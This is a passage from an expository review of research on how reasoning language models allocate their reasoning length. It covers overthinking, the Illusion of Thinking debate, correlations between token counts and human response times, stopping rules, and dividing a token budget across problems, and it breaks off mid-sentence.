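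They tested four models on AIME 2024, two easier mathematics sets and a set of programming problems. The training cut tokens by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.85 to 4.00 points. The table shows only the AIME results, averaged over eight runs, alongside those of two blunter methods: Wang and colleagues' penalty, and suppressing words such as "wait" throughout the trace.

| Model | Unchanged | Switching penalty | "Wait" and similar words suppressed | SteadyThought |
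|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 64.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 62.5% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 73.8% |

With only 30 problems, differences of two or three points could easily be noise. The 14-billion-parameter model's 11-point drop in the fourth column is harder to dismiss as noise, and it suggests that second thoughts help on hard problems. Across all four test sets, the switching penalty raised scores by 0.05 to 1.75 points, much less than QwQ gained on AIME in the original paper.

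SteadyThought raised Qwen3-8B's score on the programming problems from 71.8% to 83.2%, which accounts for most of the model's average improvement. But simply suppressing words like "wait" raised the score to 80.3%, so the gain probably has little to do with persistence.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether their training had just made the models stick to their first idea, even when it was wrong. They collected responses in which the first thought was wrong and made the models continue from it. Qwen3-8B recovered 23.5% of the time before training and 26.6% after, while the small model went from 13.2% to 20.3%. So the training doesn't seem to have damaged their ability to abandon a bad idea, and both models needed about 30% fewer tokens to do so.

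### Does effort fall on the hardest puzzles?

The models in these studies generally write more as problems get harder, even when the extra text doesn't help. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported an exception in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. As they added disks, the models' reasoning traces grew longer, but near the point where accuracy fell to zero, the traces began to shrink, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

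The result drew attention because it looks like giving up. It also matches the worked example, where the best budget rises with difficulty and then falls.

Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the puzzles were at fault. He argued that some Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at five tokens a move is more than 160,000 tokens, and the models were allowed only 64,000. Some responses included a note that the list was being cut short because it was too long. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, have no solution, so the study had marked models as failing for not solving them. When he asked for a short program that would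 print the Hanoi moves, models did well at 15 disks.

The output limit is a good explanation at 15 disks but not at 8, where the 255-move solution fits in about 1,300 tokens. Asking for a program also changes the task, because the standard program for this puzzle appears in many textbooks and a model can write it without tracking the disks.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which mostly removes the problem of output length. The models still began to fail at around eight disks, so the critics were only partly right about that puzzle. The river crossing results supported Lawsen's criticism, since models handled puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the study used only solvable versions.

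A collapse in accuracy doesn't need any loss of effort to explain it. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never repairs an error, it completes 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time and 1,023 moves, the number for ten disks, 36% of the time. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate also rises as the chain gets longer, because the network has more trouble picking out the current state from everything it has written. In their model, the chance of an error-free chain of m steps is at most

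exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/2L)

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start and γ/L is how much it rises with each step. They estimate γ/L at about 0.001 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models. The rising part alone then multiplies the chance of an error-free chain by 0.95 after 10 steps, 0.63 after 30 and 0.28 after 50.

Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on puzzles that involve putting shuffled items in order. Accuracy fell below 50% once the shortest solution reached between 19 and 31 moves. Prompting the models to reason for longer added only 0.8 percentage points, and training on traces of the ideal length added 0.9. Models that could run a program scored 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone. Guo and colleagues interpret these results as a limit on capacity rather than willingness. The small gains from changing reasoning length fit that interpretation,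 though a prompt asking for more reasoning may only produce more words. A rising error rate per step is also only one way to fit the accuracy curve, and they acknowledge that they did not measure per-step error rates directly.

None of this explains why the traces got shorter. Mistakes alone need not shorten a trace, since Qwen3.5-9B evidently keeps making them for 60,000 tokens. The models may have switched to describing the method, which takes less working out, because the full list of moves would be too long. Or they may have learned that attempts at very hard puzzles rarely succeed. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by keeping the puzzle hard and making the answer short, for example by asking only for the position of the disks after the 500th move. If traces still shrink as disks are added, the length of the answer isn't the reason.

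### Two questions at once

A well-calibrated model should need about as much reasoning for two unrelated questions together as for the same two questions separately. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) tests this by joining pairs of independent questions into one prompt and comparing the length of the reasoning trace with the sum of the two separate lengths. If a model writes 600 tokens for one question and 900 for the other, it should write about 1,500 for the pair. The reasoning models in the study generally missed the sum by a wide margin.

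The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and square the result, and that it did worse on the two-step task. In the paper's other tests, more steps usually produced longer traces, so this result is an exception. It suggests that trace length depends on what kind of question the prompt resembles as well as on the work it requires.

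A model isn't always wrong to reason for a different length on a combined task than the sum of its lengths on the parts. The budget formula gives additive budgets only if each part earns its own reward. In the worked example, the best budget for a problem with τ = 5 is 6.9 thousand tokens when a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If two such problems are combined and earn a reward of 1 only when both answers are correct, the best budget for the pair is zero, because the expected reward never exceeds the penalty for the tokens used. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often gives this kind of all-or-nothing reward. But that doesn't justify using more tokens on a single step than on a task that contains it, if the step alone earns no more reward.

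The researchers then fine-tuned models on traces whose lengths were closer to additive. The models' own reasoning lengths became closer to additive, and their scores on reasoning tests improved. The selected traces also had to be correct, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from their lengths.

### Could one bad stopping rule explain both failures?

Overthinking and underthinking could have the same cause. Suppose a model continues a line of reasoning, or accepts an answer, only when it is at least 90% sure of it, and suppose it habitually underestimates its own work. If it estimates a 60% chance of success for a line that would succeed 95% of the time, it switches to another line, which is underthinking. If it reaches an answer that is almost certainly right but rates it at 80%, it checks again, which is overthinking. In a long trace, the same model will do both.

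SteadyThought is the best evidence for this account. It uses one kind of training, teaching a model to recognise a promising thought and stay with it, and this made traces shorter and answers slightly better in all four models. The test doesn't isolate one effect, because the method as described doesn't require the original response to be wrong. The training must therefore discourage both pointless checking after a success and the abandoning of good ideas. The missing-premise results also fit, since those models identified the decisive fact but then behaved as if they weren't sure enough to act on it.

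Relaxing the threshold mostly doesn't help, though, as it should if the threshold were simply too strict. Stopping once an answer had settled lowered accuracy in the image models, and suppressing words like "wait" lowered AIME scores in three models out of four. A model that passes through the right answer but ends on a wrong one has also been overconfident about something. The problem seems to lie more in how poorly the models' confidence separates good lines of reasoning from bad ones than in how much confidence they require. Fixing that takes better information rather than a different threshold, which is presumably why selective methods do better than blunt ones.

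A shared rule of this kind could plausibly explain most of the rechecking on easy questions and much of the switching on hard ones. It doesn't predict shorter traces on the hardest puzzles, because an unsure model should write more. It also doesn't explain why irrelevant details influence the model more as it reasons longer, or why squaring a number takes longer than adding and then squaring. The model in the example stops when it is confident enough, regardless of how much compute the tokens take or how valuable the answer is, so it can reason too much or too little without having anything that counts as an effort cost.

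## Do models reason longest on the problems people find hardest?

Models reason longest on the problems people find hardest in most of the tasks researchers have tried. The main evidence comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people and counted the models' tokens. The models tended to use more tokens on problems that took people longer, and they used the most on the kinds of problem that took people longest. An early version of the study covered four kinds of reasoning. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025 covered seven and drew three critical letters within about six months.

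### The tasks and the measurements

Two of the seven tasks were arithmetic, one in digits and one in words. Another used puzzles from ARC, in which a person sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang later adapted all the tasks except the grid puzzles for *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, which lists the following numbers of problems and participants.

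| Task | What it asks for | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and in words | The result of a calculation | 84 of each | 60 |
| Syllogisms | A deduction from two premises | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | An inference along a chain, such as who is tallest | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive reasoning | A judgement about causes in a short scenario | 144 | 58 |

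The human times were measured to the millisecond. De Varda and colleagues didn't time the models because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's speed depends more on the hardware than on how much work the problem takes. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, and they got similar results when they repeated the analysis on five other open models, apparently QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5-Air and both sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

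### Two correlations

The study reports two correlations for DeepSeek-R1, and they answer different questions.

The within-task correlation measures how closely average human response time and token count rise together across problems of the same kind, such as the 32 syllogisms. It averaged 0.57 over the seven tasks, which accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Plenty of problems that people find slow therefore get fairly short traces, and plenty that people solve quickly get fairly long ones. The correlation also varied widely between tasks, though sources disagree on the lowest value. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, gives the range as 0.34 to 0.89, while *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* gives 0.27 for relational reasoning.

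The cross-task correlation was 0.97, calculated from seven data points, each pairing one task's average human time with its average token count. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

Chance is a lesser worry with seven points, because the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to just under 1 for the correlation. But the interval widens quickly with less data. Hu and Wang found a cross-task correlation of about 0.89 in the GPT-OSS models when the grid puzzles were excluded, and the interval for those six points is 0.28 to 0.99. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, but researchers chose them to be very different.

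A bigger problem is that a model can get a high cross-task correlation without reasoning longer on the harder problems within each task. Suppose someone shuffled R1's token counts at random within each task. The within-task correlations would fall to around zero, but the task averages would not change, so the cross-task correlation would still be 0.97. A model could get this score just by recognising the kind of problem and writing the usual amount for that kind. Reading time may also raise the correlation, since a scenario about causes takes longer to read than a sum.

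Davidson's own experiment shows how much grouping can raise a correlation. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy, then gave six reasoning models the same pairs. For individual decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's token count was only 0.15 to 0.19. When he averaged the decisions by the combination of offensive language in the two posts, it rose to 0.85 to 0.93. Much of the difference is noise that averaging removes, because one person's time on one question depends on many things besides difficulty. But averaging also removes any real disagreement about particular posts. The within-task figure of 0.57 falls between these results because it averages over people but keeps the problems separate. It is therefore the better measure of whether models and people find the same problems hard.

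### The objections in PNAS

Hu and Wang summarise the three letters and the replies to them. (Hu wrote one of the letters.)

Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't show a similar mechanism, and compared the two systems to a bird and a car. To extend the analogy, both take longer to cover longer distances, but they move by different means. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim was about the rational level, meaning how a system distributes its effort given the problems it faces, and not about a shared mechanism. They thought the similarity at that level was worth explaining. Davidson defends the same position, arguing that two systems that work differently inside can each adapt to the structure of a task.

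The reply is fair, but it makes the claim much more modest. Even a program that does long multiplication takes longer on bigger numbers, so the match between models' reasoning length and human difficulty may reflect something about the problems more than about how models and people think.

Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also noted that models write long traces for sums such as 2 + 2. They suspected that models had learned templates for how wordy to be and weren't adjusting computation to the problem.

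The accuracy result probably depends on the tasks. Sun and colleagues found that higher effort settings raised several models' scores on competition maths and software problems. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran 11 models at various thinking levels on 820 new problems that each combine several kinds of reasoning. In several model families, going from the lowest level to the highest raised estimated ability by 0.6 to 0.9 logits. If a problem's score, measured in logits, rises one for one with ability, this would lift a score of 50% to between 65% and 71%. Easy tasks are a poor test of the effect because a model can't gain much from extra effort on problems it already solves.

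In response to the point about 2 + 2, De Varda and colleagues said that models do write more as sums get harder, and that even the simplest problem gets some minimum of text. General wordiness doesn't affect the correlation with human times, which would be the same if a model wrote ten times as much on every problem. Wordiness on trivial sums is more of a problem for the idea that models have an effort cost, because an agent with such a cost would have good reason to cut text that doesn't help, and could do so most safely on those sums.

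In a letter, Hu questioned whether traces record the cost of thinking. The written steps might influence what the model writes next without reporting the computation that produces the answer. Independent research supports part of this. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in open models had minimal causal effect on their answers to maths questions, and removing half the steps barely hurt performance.

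De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can track the effort a problem takes even if the trace is an unreliable account of the reasoning, just as people's response times can be informative even when they describe their own thinking inaccurately. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't happen in language.

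This works if useless text makes up about the same share of every trace, because a constant share doesn't affect a correlation between logarithms. It works less well if models pad more on hard problems, which GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers could cause. Some of the agreement with people might then come from padding. Measuring each step's contribution on easy and hard problems would show how much, but Hu and Wang describe no such test in the letters and replies.

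### Does the effort setting change the match?

Hu and Wang thought the exchange had not addressed whether the match depends on how much effort the model is told to use. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on the six tasks at low, medium and high effort, and correlated log token count with log human response time for each combination.

The researchers set out three possible results beforehand. More effort might improve the match between reasoning length and human effort, if the extra computation follows the problem's difficulty more closely. The match might be best at medium effort, if models think too little at low effort and too much at high effort. Or it might stay the same, if training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems.

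The correlation between how long the models reasoned and how hard people found the problems stayed almost the same across effort settings. Every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.24 to 0.87 in the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 in the larger one. After a standard transformation, the average was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. The cross-task correlations at those settings were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892.

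The experiment is weak evidence for Hu and Wang's conclusion that models learn their allocation policy in training and that the effort setting doesn't disturb it, though the conclusion may well be right. The setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, so there was no reason to expect the correlation there to change. Arithmetic supplies four of the 12 pairs of model and task in their statistical tests, and trace length changed only modestly in the other tasks. Before giving their results, Hu and Wang say that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change length.

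A stronger setting might not have helped, since tripling the length of every trace would also leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation can change only if the setting lengthens some traces proportionally more than others, so the experiment can't distinguish a setting that does nothing from one that multiplies the length of every trace by the same factor.

The statistics are also inconclusive. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, a value below 1 favours the hypothesis that the effort setting makes no difference, but by convention only a value below one third counts as moderate evidence for it. The three comparisons gave values between 0.41 and 0.43, so someone who began with even odds would still give about a 30% chance that the setting matters.

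Hu and Wang also looked more closely at arithmetic, comparing easier and harder problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, no carrying against carrying, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. With two models and two formats, that makes 16 comparisons at each effort setting. The models used more tokens on the harder version in all 16 comparisons at low effort, all 16 at medium and 15 at high. Hu and Wang count this as 47 successes out of 48, but the arithmetic traces barely changed with effort, so it is closer to 16 tests run three times.

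Even 16 out of 16 would be unlikely to happen by chance. The carrying results also match a detail of human behaviour. People were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B likewise wrote reliably more for sums with a carry in digits at all three settings, though the smaller model didn't. This extra length is easier to explain if the model writes out its steps, since a carry adds one, than if it follows a template that assigns one length to all arithmetic.

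### Imitating a reasoning model

Training seems to affect the match between reasoning length and human response times more than the effort setting does. Developers often make a small reasoning model by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate reasoning traces written by a larger "teacher". Hu and Wang report that Hu and other colleagues compared students with teachers trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The students still wrote long traces in the teachers' style, but the average correlation between trace length and human response times was 0.34 for students and 0.64 for teachers. Trace length therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in response times for students, compared with 41% for teachers.

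The result gives some reason to doubt that models write more on hard problems simply because their training examples pair hard problems with long solutions, another explanation for the match that Davidson discusses. The students learned from exactly such examples, written by teachers whose lengths matched human times fairly well. If copying were enough, the students' lengths should have matched human times more closely than they did.

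Hu and Wang infer that reinforcement learning produces humanlike allocation of reasoning length. This is plausible because reinforcement learning adjusts length to what the model itself needs, whereas a student model learns how much text its teacher needed, which may be the wrong amount for the student.

But student models are usually smaller and less capable than their teachers, and a less capable model may struggle with different problems. Isolating the effect of the training method would require two copies of the same starting model, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, that reach similar accuracy. Results from DeepSeek-R1 are also harder to interpret because its training included imitation before reinforcement learning. Even if reinforcement learning does improve the match between reasoning length and human difficulty, a reward that doesn't penalise tokens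 provides no incentive to use fewer of them.

### Problems without visible steps

The number of steps in a sum is visible from the sum itself, so a harder test uses problems whose difficulty can't be seen this way. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur used abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the question doesn't show how hard this is to see.

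Arthur timed 120 people on 160 such items, and each person answered 40. Longer items took people more time because there was more to read, and the correlation between length and time was 0.67. He therefore predicted both response times and token counts from prompt length and correlated the residuals. After this adjustment, the token counts of all seven reasoning models still correlated to some extent with people's response times.

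| Model | Correlation with human time, prompt length controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

These figures show that reading time isn't the whole explanation. They are probably a little low, because each comes from a single run per item. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, with some randomness in its choice of words, its correlation rose to 0.55. Human times are noisy too, so no model could account for all of their variation. Arthur estimates that the best model accounts for 35% of the variation that any model could account for.

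The last row fits poorly with the claim that reinforcement learning is responsible. DeepSeek-V3 was only prompted to think step by step, yet the gap between it and R1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). With 160 items, the study could easily miss a real difference of that size, so this comparison neither contradicts nor supports the distillation result.

People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 48% of the time on the items R1 got wrong, about the same as guessing, and 83% of the time on the ones it got right. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. Another possibility is that some of the official answers are debatable, in which case people and models would have good reason to take longer on the same items.

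Davidson's moderation task has no official answers, but some of its comparisons were designed to be harder than others. When only one of the two posts contains a slur, a person can choose quickly on that basis. When both contain the same slur, the person has to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies. People took about 31% longer in those cases, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. Davidson acknowledges that the models may just have learned to write at length about ambiguous comparisons. Even so, the tendency to write more on harder problems isn't limited to those whose answers a program can check.

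The match between how long models reason and how hard people find a problem doesn't hold for every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used invented words that look Italian but mean nothing. In one experiment, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words seemed closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants. People agreed with each other far more on some items than on others, so the task has easy and hard cases.

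Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini on both experiments, with a plain prompt and with one asking the model to answer as a native Italian speaker. Only one of the eight correlations between tokens and human time was reliable, at 0.28 for o4-mini with the plain prompt in the first experiment. Even if no relationship existed, eight independent tests at the usual threshold would have a one in three chance of producing at least one such result. In the second experiment, o4-mini wrote more on items people disagreed on, but R1's token counts showed no reliable relationship with either human time or disagreement.

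With only fifty items, a single test would miss a true correlation of 0.33, the value found in the abduction study, about a third of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for missing it in all four of R1's tests. A better explanation is that different items were difficult for R1 and for people. In the first experiment, R1's choices agreed with people's about as often as chance would predict, and over three runs it gave the same answer to only 32% to 52% of the items, compared with 25% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into tokens may hide the fragments of words that guide an Italian reader. Without those clues, a model has no basis for separating easy items from hard ones. Reasoning length therefore seems to follow what is hard for the model, and it matches human time when the same things are hard for both.

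### What a match with human times can establish

All of this concerns only the first of the five signatures, thinking more on harder problems, and only the range of difficulty where the best budget is still rising. Over that range, an agent with an effort cost is almost impossible to tell apart from a procedure without one. With V = 1 and λ = 0.05, the best budgets for difficulties of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are 1.8, 3.0, 4.6 and 6.9 thousand tokens, and the correlation between log difficulty and log budget is 0.99. For a procedure that always writes three times τ, whatever the answer is worth, the correlation is 1.00.

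Correlations across problems can also hide differences between models and people on the same problem. Models spend more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get it right, as Han-yu Wang found, while people spend less time. None of these experiments varied what a correct answer was worth to the model or let it choose an easier task, so they don't test the other four signatures.

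## Do models stop when further reasoning is no longer worth its cost?

Models write more on the problems people find hard, but this does not show when they give up. Giving up at the right moment is the fourth signature of an effort cost. It requires a different rule from the fixed-budget formula because an agent learns as it works, and a long stretch of failure is evidence that the problem may be too hard for it.

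Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable for a given agent. If it is solvable, each thousand tokens has a 0.1 chance of solving it. The agent recognises a solution when it finds one, a solution is worth 1, and a thousand tokens costs 0.02. After t thousand fruitless tokens, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the problem is solvable at

0.9ᵗ / (1 + 0.9ᵗ)

The next thousand tokens is worth a tenth of that chance, times the value of a solution.

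| Fruitless tokens (thousands) | Chance the problem is solvable | Worth of the next thousand, solution worth 1 | Worth of the next thousand, solution worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 32% | 0.032 | 0.065 |
| 13 | 20.3% | 0.0203 | 0.041 |
| 14 | 18.6% | 0.0186 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 10.8% | 0.011 | 0.0217 |
| 21 | 9.9% | 0.010 | 0.0197 |

A rational solver continues while the next thousand tokens are worth more than 0.02, so it stops after about 14,000 tokens without a solution, or about 21,000 if a solution is worth 2. This rule applies the value of computation step by step. Looking one step ahead is enough because each failure lowers the expected value of the next thousand tokens.

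Higher stakes would lengthen failed attempts more than successful ones. Doubling the value lengthens a failed attempt from 14,000 tokens to 21,000, and the average successful attempt from about 5,800 to 7,400.

### Long failures

Han-yu Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' released data to look for a difference in persistence. He compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which controls for the tendency of hard problems to produce both long attempts and wrong answers. His measure, the correctness slope, is the average difference in log duration between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. A positive slope means successful attempts take longer.

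| Task | Slope for people | Slope for models | Model slope minus human slope, joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (the coloured grids from ARC) | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones (31% based on the slope of −0.27 in another of Wang's tables). In the joint analysis, the estimated difference between the slopes was −0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.50.

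Without the control for difficulty, the models' failed traces on these puzzles were more than twice as long as their successful ones. Most of that difference therefore came from how hard the puzzles were. The models got only about 15% of their scored answers right.

The slopes had the same signs in the intuitive task, though the human slope could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The relational task differed. Models' successful attempts were also longer there when Wang analysed the models alone, but the models' slope became negative (−0.50) in the joint analysis.

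The flip is a reason to be cautious about all the joint figures. The joint analysis gives each problem one level of difficulty, shared by people and models, and the much larger human sample mostly determines it. The analysis therefore treats a problem that is hard only for models as ordinary, and the models' long failed traces on it add to the gap. On the visual puzzles, the slopes from the separate analyses differ by about 0.5, which is probably closer to the real gap than 0.66. On the relational task, each model made only five to eight errors, so neither figure for the models is very reliable.

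Some human failures look like early quitting. On the visual puzzles, the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The human slope was also steeper on the hardest quarter of puzzles (+0.32) than on the easiest (+0.13), as one would expect if more people gave up early on hard ones. The models' failed traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length. On the relational task, they also contained more repetition.

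### Would a rational solver fail quickly?

A negative correctness slope can't show that people have a quitting rule and models lack one. The rational solver in the example has such a rule, but its failures all last 14,000 tokens, because it never gives up sooner, while its successes average 5,800. Its slope is about −1.15, far more negative than the one Wang found for models.

People's positive slope doesn't require a better rule either, because differences between people can produce it. Suppose half of a group has the cost of 0.02 from the example and the other half has 0.048. The second half gives up after the first thousand tokens' worth of work and nearly always fails. Pooling everyone's attempts gives a slope of about +0.29, although every person follows the same rational rule. The human data don't identify participants, so Wang could compare only different people on the same puzzle.

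The model data have a similar gap. Each model made one attempt at each item, so the pooled slope compares one model's success with another's failure. It can't show what a single model does when it solves a puzzle on one try and fails on the next. The standard loss is also biased towards long wrong answers, so training may have lengthened the failed attempts for a reason unrelated to persistence.

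Even when a model clearly persists too long, the cause could be either overconfidence or a low effort cost, since both produce the same long failures. If the solver in the example began 90% sure that the problem was solvable, it would work for about 35,000 tokens before quitting, with the same cost per token. Wang similarly points out that people and models might expect the same gain from another step but value it differently, or might expect different gains.

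He proposes an experiment that would measure the gain directly. Researchers would randomly assign the same model-problem pairs to different token budgets and sample repeated answers under fixed settings. They would use one procedure to extract an answer when the reasoning ends or the budget runs out, then estimate the chance of a correct answer at each budget. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, long failures may be a drawback of a policy that works well on average. If accuracy levels off while traces keep growing, the extra text is wasted.

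Random assignment matters because a model ordinarily determines its own reasoning length, and it tends to write more when it is doing badly. But near 50% accuracy, detecting a gain of two percentage points between neighbouring budgets would take roughly 10,000 answers at each budget. The experiment would also measure an average, whereas a quitting rule depends on how a particular attempt is going. Researchers would still need to compare the point where gains become small with the point where the model stops without a limit.

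*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) comes close to that comparison, though it had a different purpose. It had Claude Haiku 5.5 make simulated laboratory decisions, such as whether to accept or reject a sample, for which the best choice could be calculated exactly. The model's thinking mode let it decide how much to reason. At low effort, thinking cut the average loss from bad decisions from 0.268 to 0.057, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns about 1. Medium and high effort brought no further detectable gain, though high effort raised the cost per decision by about a third. Haiku seems to have stopped near the point where more thinking no longer helped when set to low effort, and to have continued past that point when set to high effort.

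They also found that Haiku thought longest on some of its most valuable answers. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.53 more than rejecting the sample, about ten times the figure for answers with none. But this compares each answer with rejecting the sample, not with what the model would have answered after less thought, so the difference may only reflect that good samples took longer to recognise.

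### Choosing a cheaper method

An agent can also save effort by changing how it works. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models puzzles in which two of several on-off variables determine an outcome. Each puzzle provided a record of trials and the logical rule linking the two variables to the outcome, and the model had to find the right pair. It could test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that a trial contradicted. Elimination requires keeping track of many pairs at once.

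How much work elimination saves depends on the rule. With 16 variables, there are 120 possible pairs. After a trial in which eight variables are on and the outcome is on, 28 pairs remain if the rule requires both variables to be on, compared with 64 if it requires exactly one to be on (XOR).

Hu and colleagues ran 3,000 such puzzles on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model, and on ordinary versions of both. With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs one by one. As the number of variables rose, they shifted towards elimination. On XOR puzzles, however, the Qwen models kept testing pairs and the DeepSeek models shifted less. R1's output grew steadily with the number of variables and trials.

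Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges by itself when models reason at length. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited computation, taking into account how much is used. They say nothing in the models' training rewarded saving computation. The models' shift in method is more interesting evidence than the growth in reasoning length, which any procedure would show. The models shift towards the method that prunes well on problems where pruning works.

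This result doesn't establish a cost, however. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether models chose the shorter method for each puzzle or just the more reliable one, and reliability would matter even if extra tokens had no cost. Models may also have copied the habit from worked solutions, since people write out every pair only when there are few. Puzzle size and the number of trials explain a modest part of the choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.16), and the labels came from another language model, which agreed with human labels 86% of the time. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the traces may be longer because attention has trouble keeping track of intermediate results, so models need more text. A better test would add a penalty for each token. If models weigh cost against gain, raising the penalty should change the puzzle size at which they switch methods.

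### Dividing one budget among many problems

The example so far used an assumed cost per token. When several problems share a budget, the cost comes from the problems themselves, because a token used on one is unavailable for the others. Economists call this an opportunity cost. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) describes the task as a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a limited space, except that nobody knows an item's size or value until after packing it.

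Suppose a solver has a fixed number of tokens to divide among twenty copies of the problem in the worked example. The first thousand tokens on a problem bring an expected gain of 0.050, and if those fail to solve it, the next thousand bring 0.047. The solver should therefore give every problem a thousand tokens before giving any a second thousand, provided that it can return to a problem and resume where it left off.

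Models tend to keep reasoning past the point where it is worthwhile. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models could see every question and its point value, and could answer in any order, but they mostly followed the order given. Later questions received less reasoning, even after adjusting for difficulty. The correlation between a question's position and the amount of reasoning it received was −0.17 with five questions and −0.48 with twenty. On the twenty-question exams, the five open models that Fan and colleagues ran themselves did substantial work on only 40% of the questions.

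The models used more tokens on harder questions in the short exams (a correlation of +0.33), but the correlation fell to +0.11 in the long ones. Fan and colleagues interpret this as models continuing to reason once they are working on a hard question, rather than deciding beforehand to give it more tokens. Token use was barely correlated with the questions' point values (0.00 to +0.11). When asked to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth the most points.

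Working in order can be reasonable, since real problems often need sustained work before they produce any result. A model that tracks its token use poorly would also neglect the later questions, even if its plan included them. But a solver that stopped according to its returns should abandon some early questions sooner when fifteen more are waiting, whereas the models' coverage fell by half.

### Plans that underestimate the work

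Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, separated planning from solving. Their test has three stages.

1. The model attempts every problem on its own, once, and the researchers record whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used.
2. It then sees about 30 of the problems together, with a budget equal to half the tokens it used on them. It writes a plan that lists which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. Every problem is worth one point.
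3. The researchers score the plan against the recorded attempts, without running the model again.

The score, called triage efficiency, is

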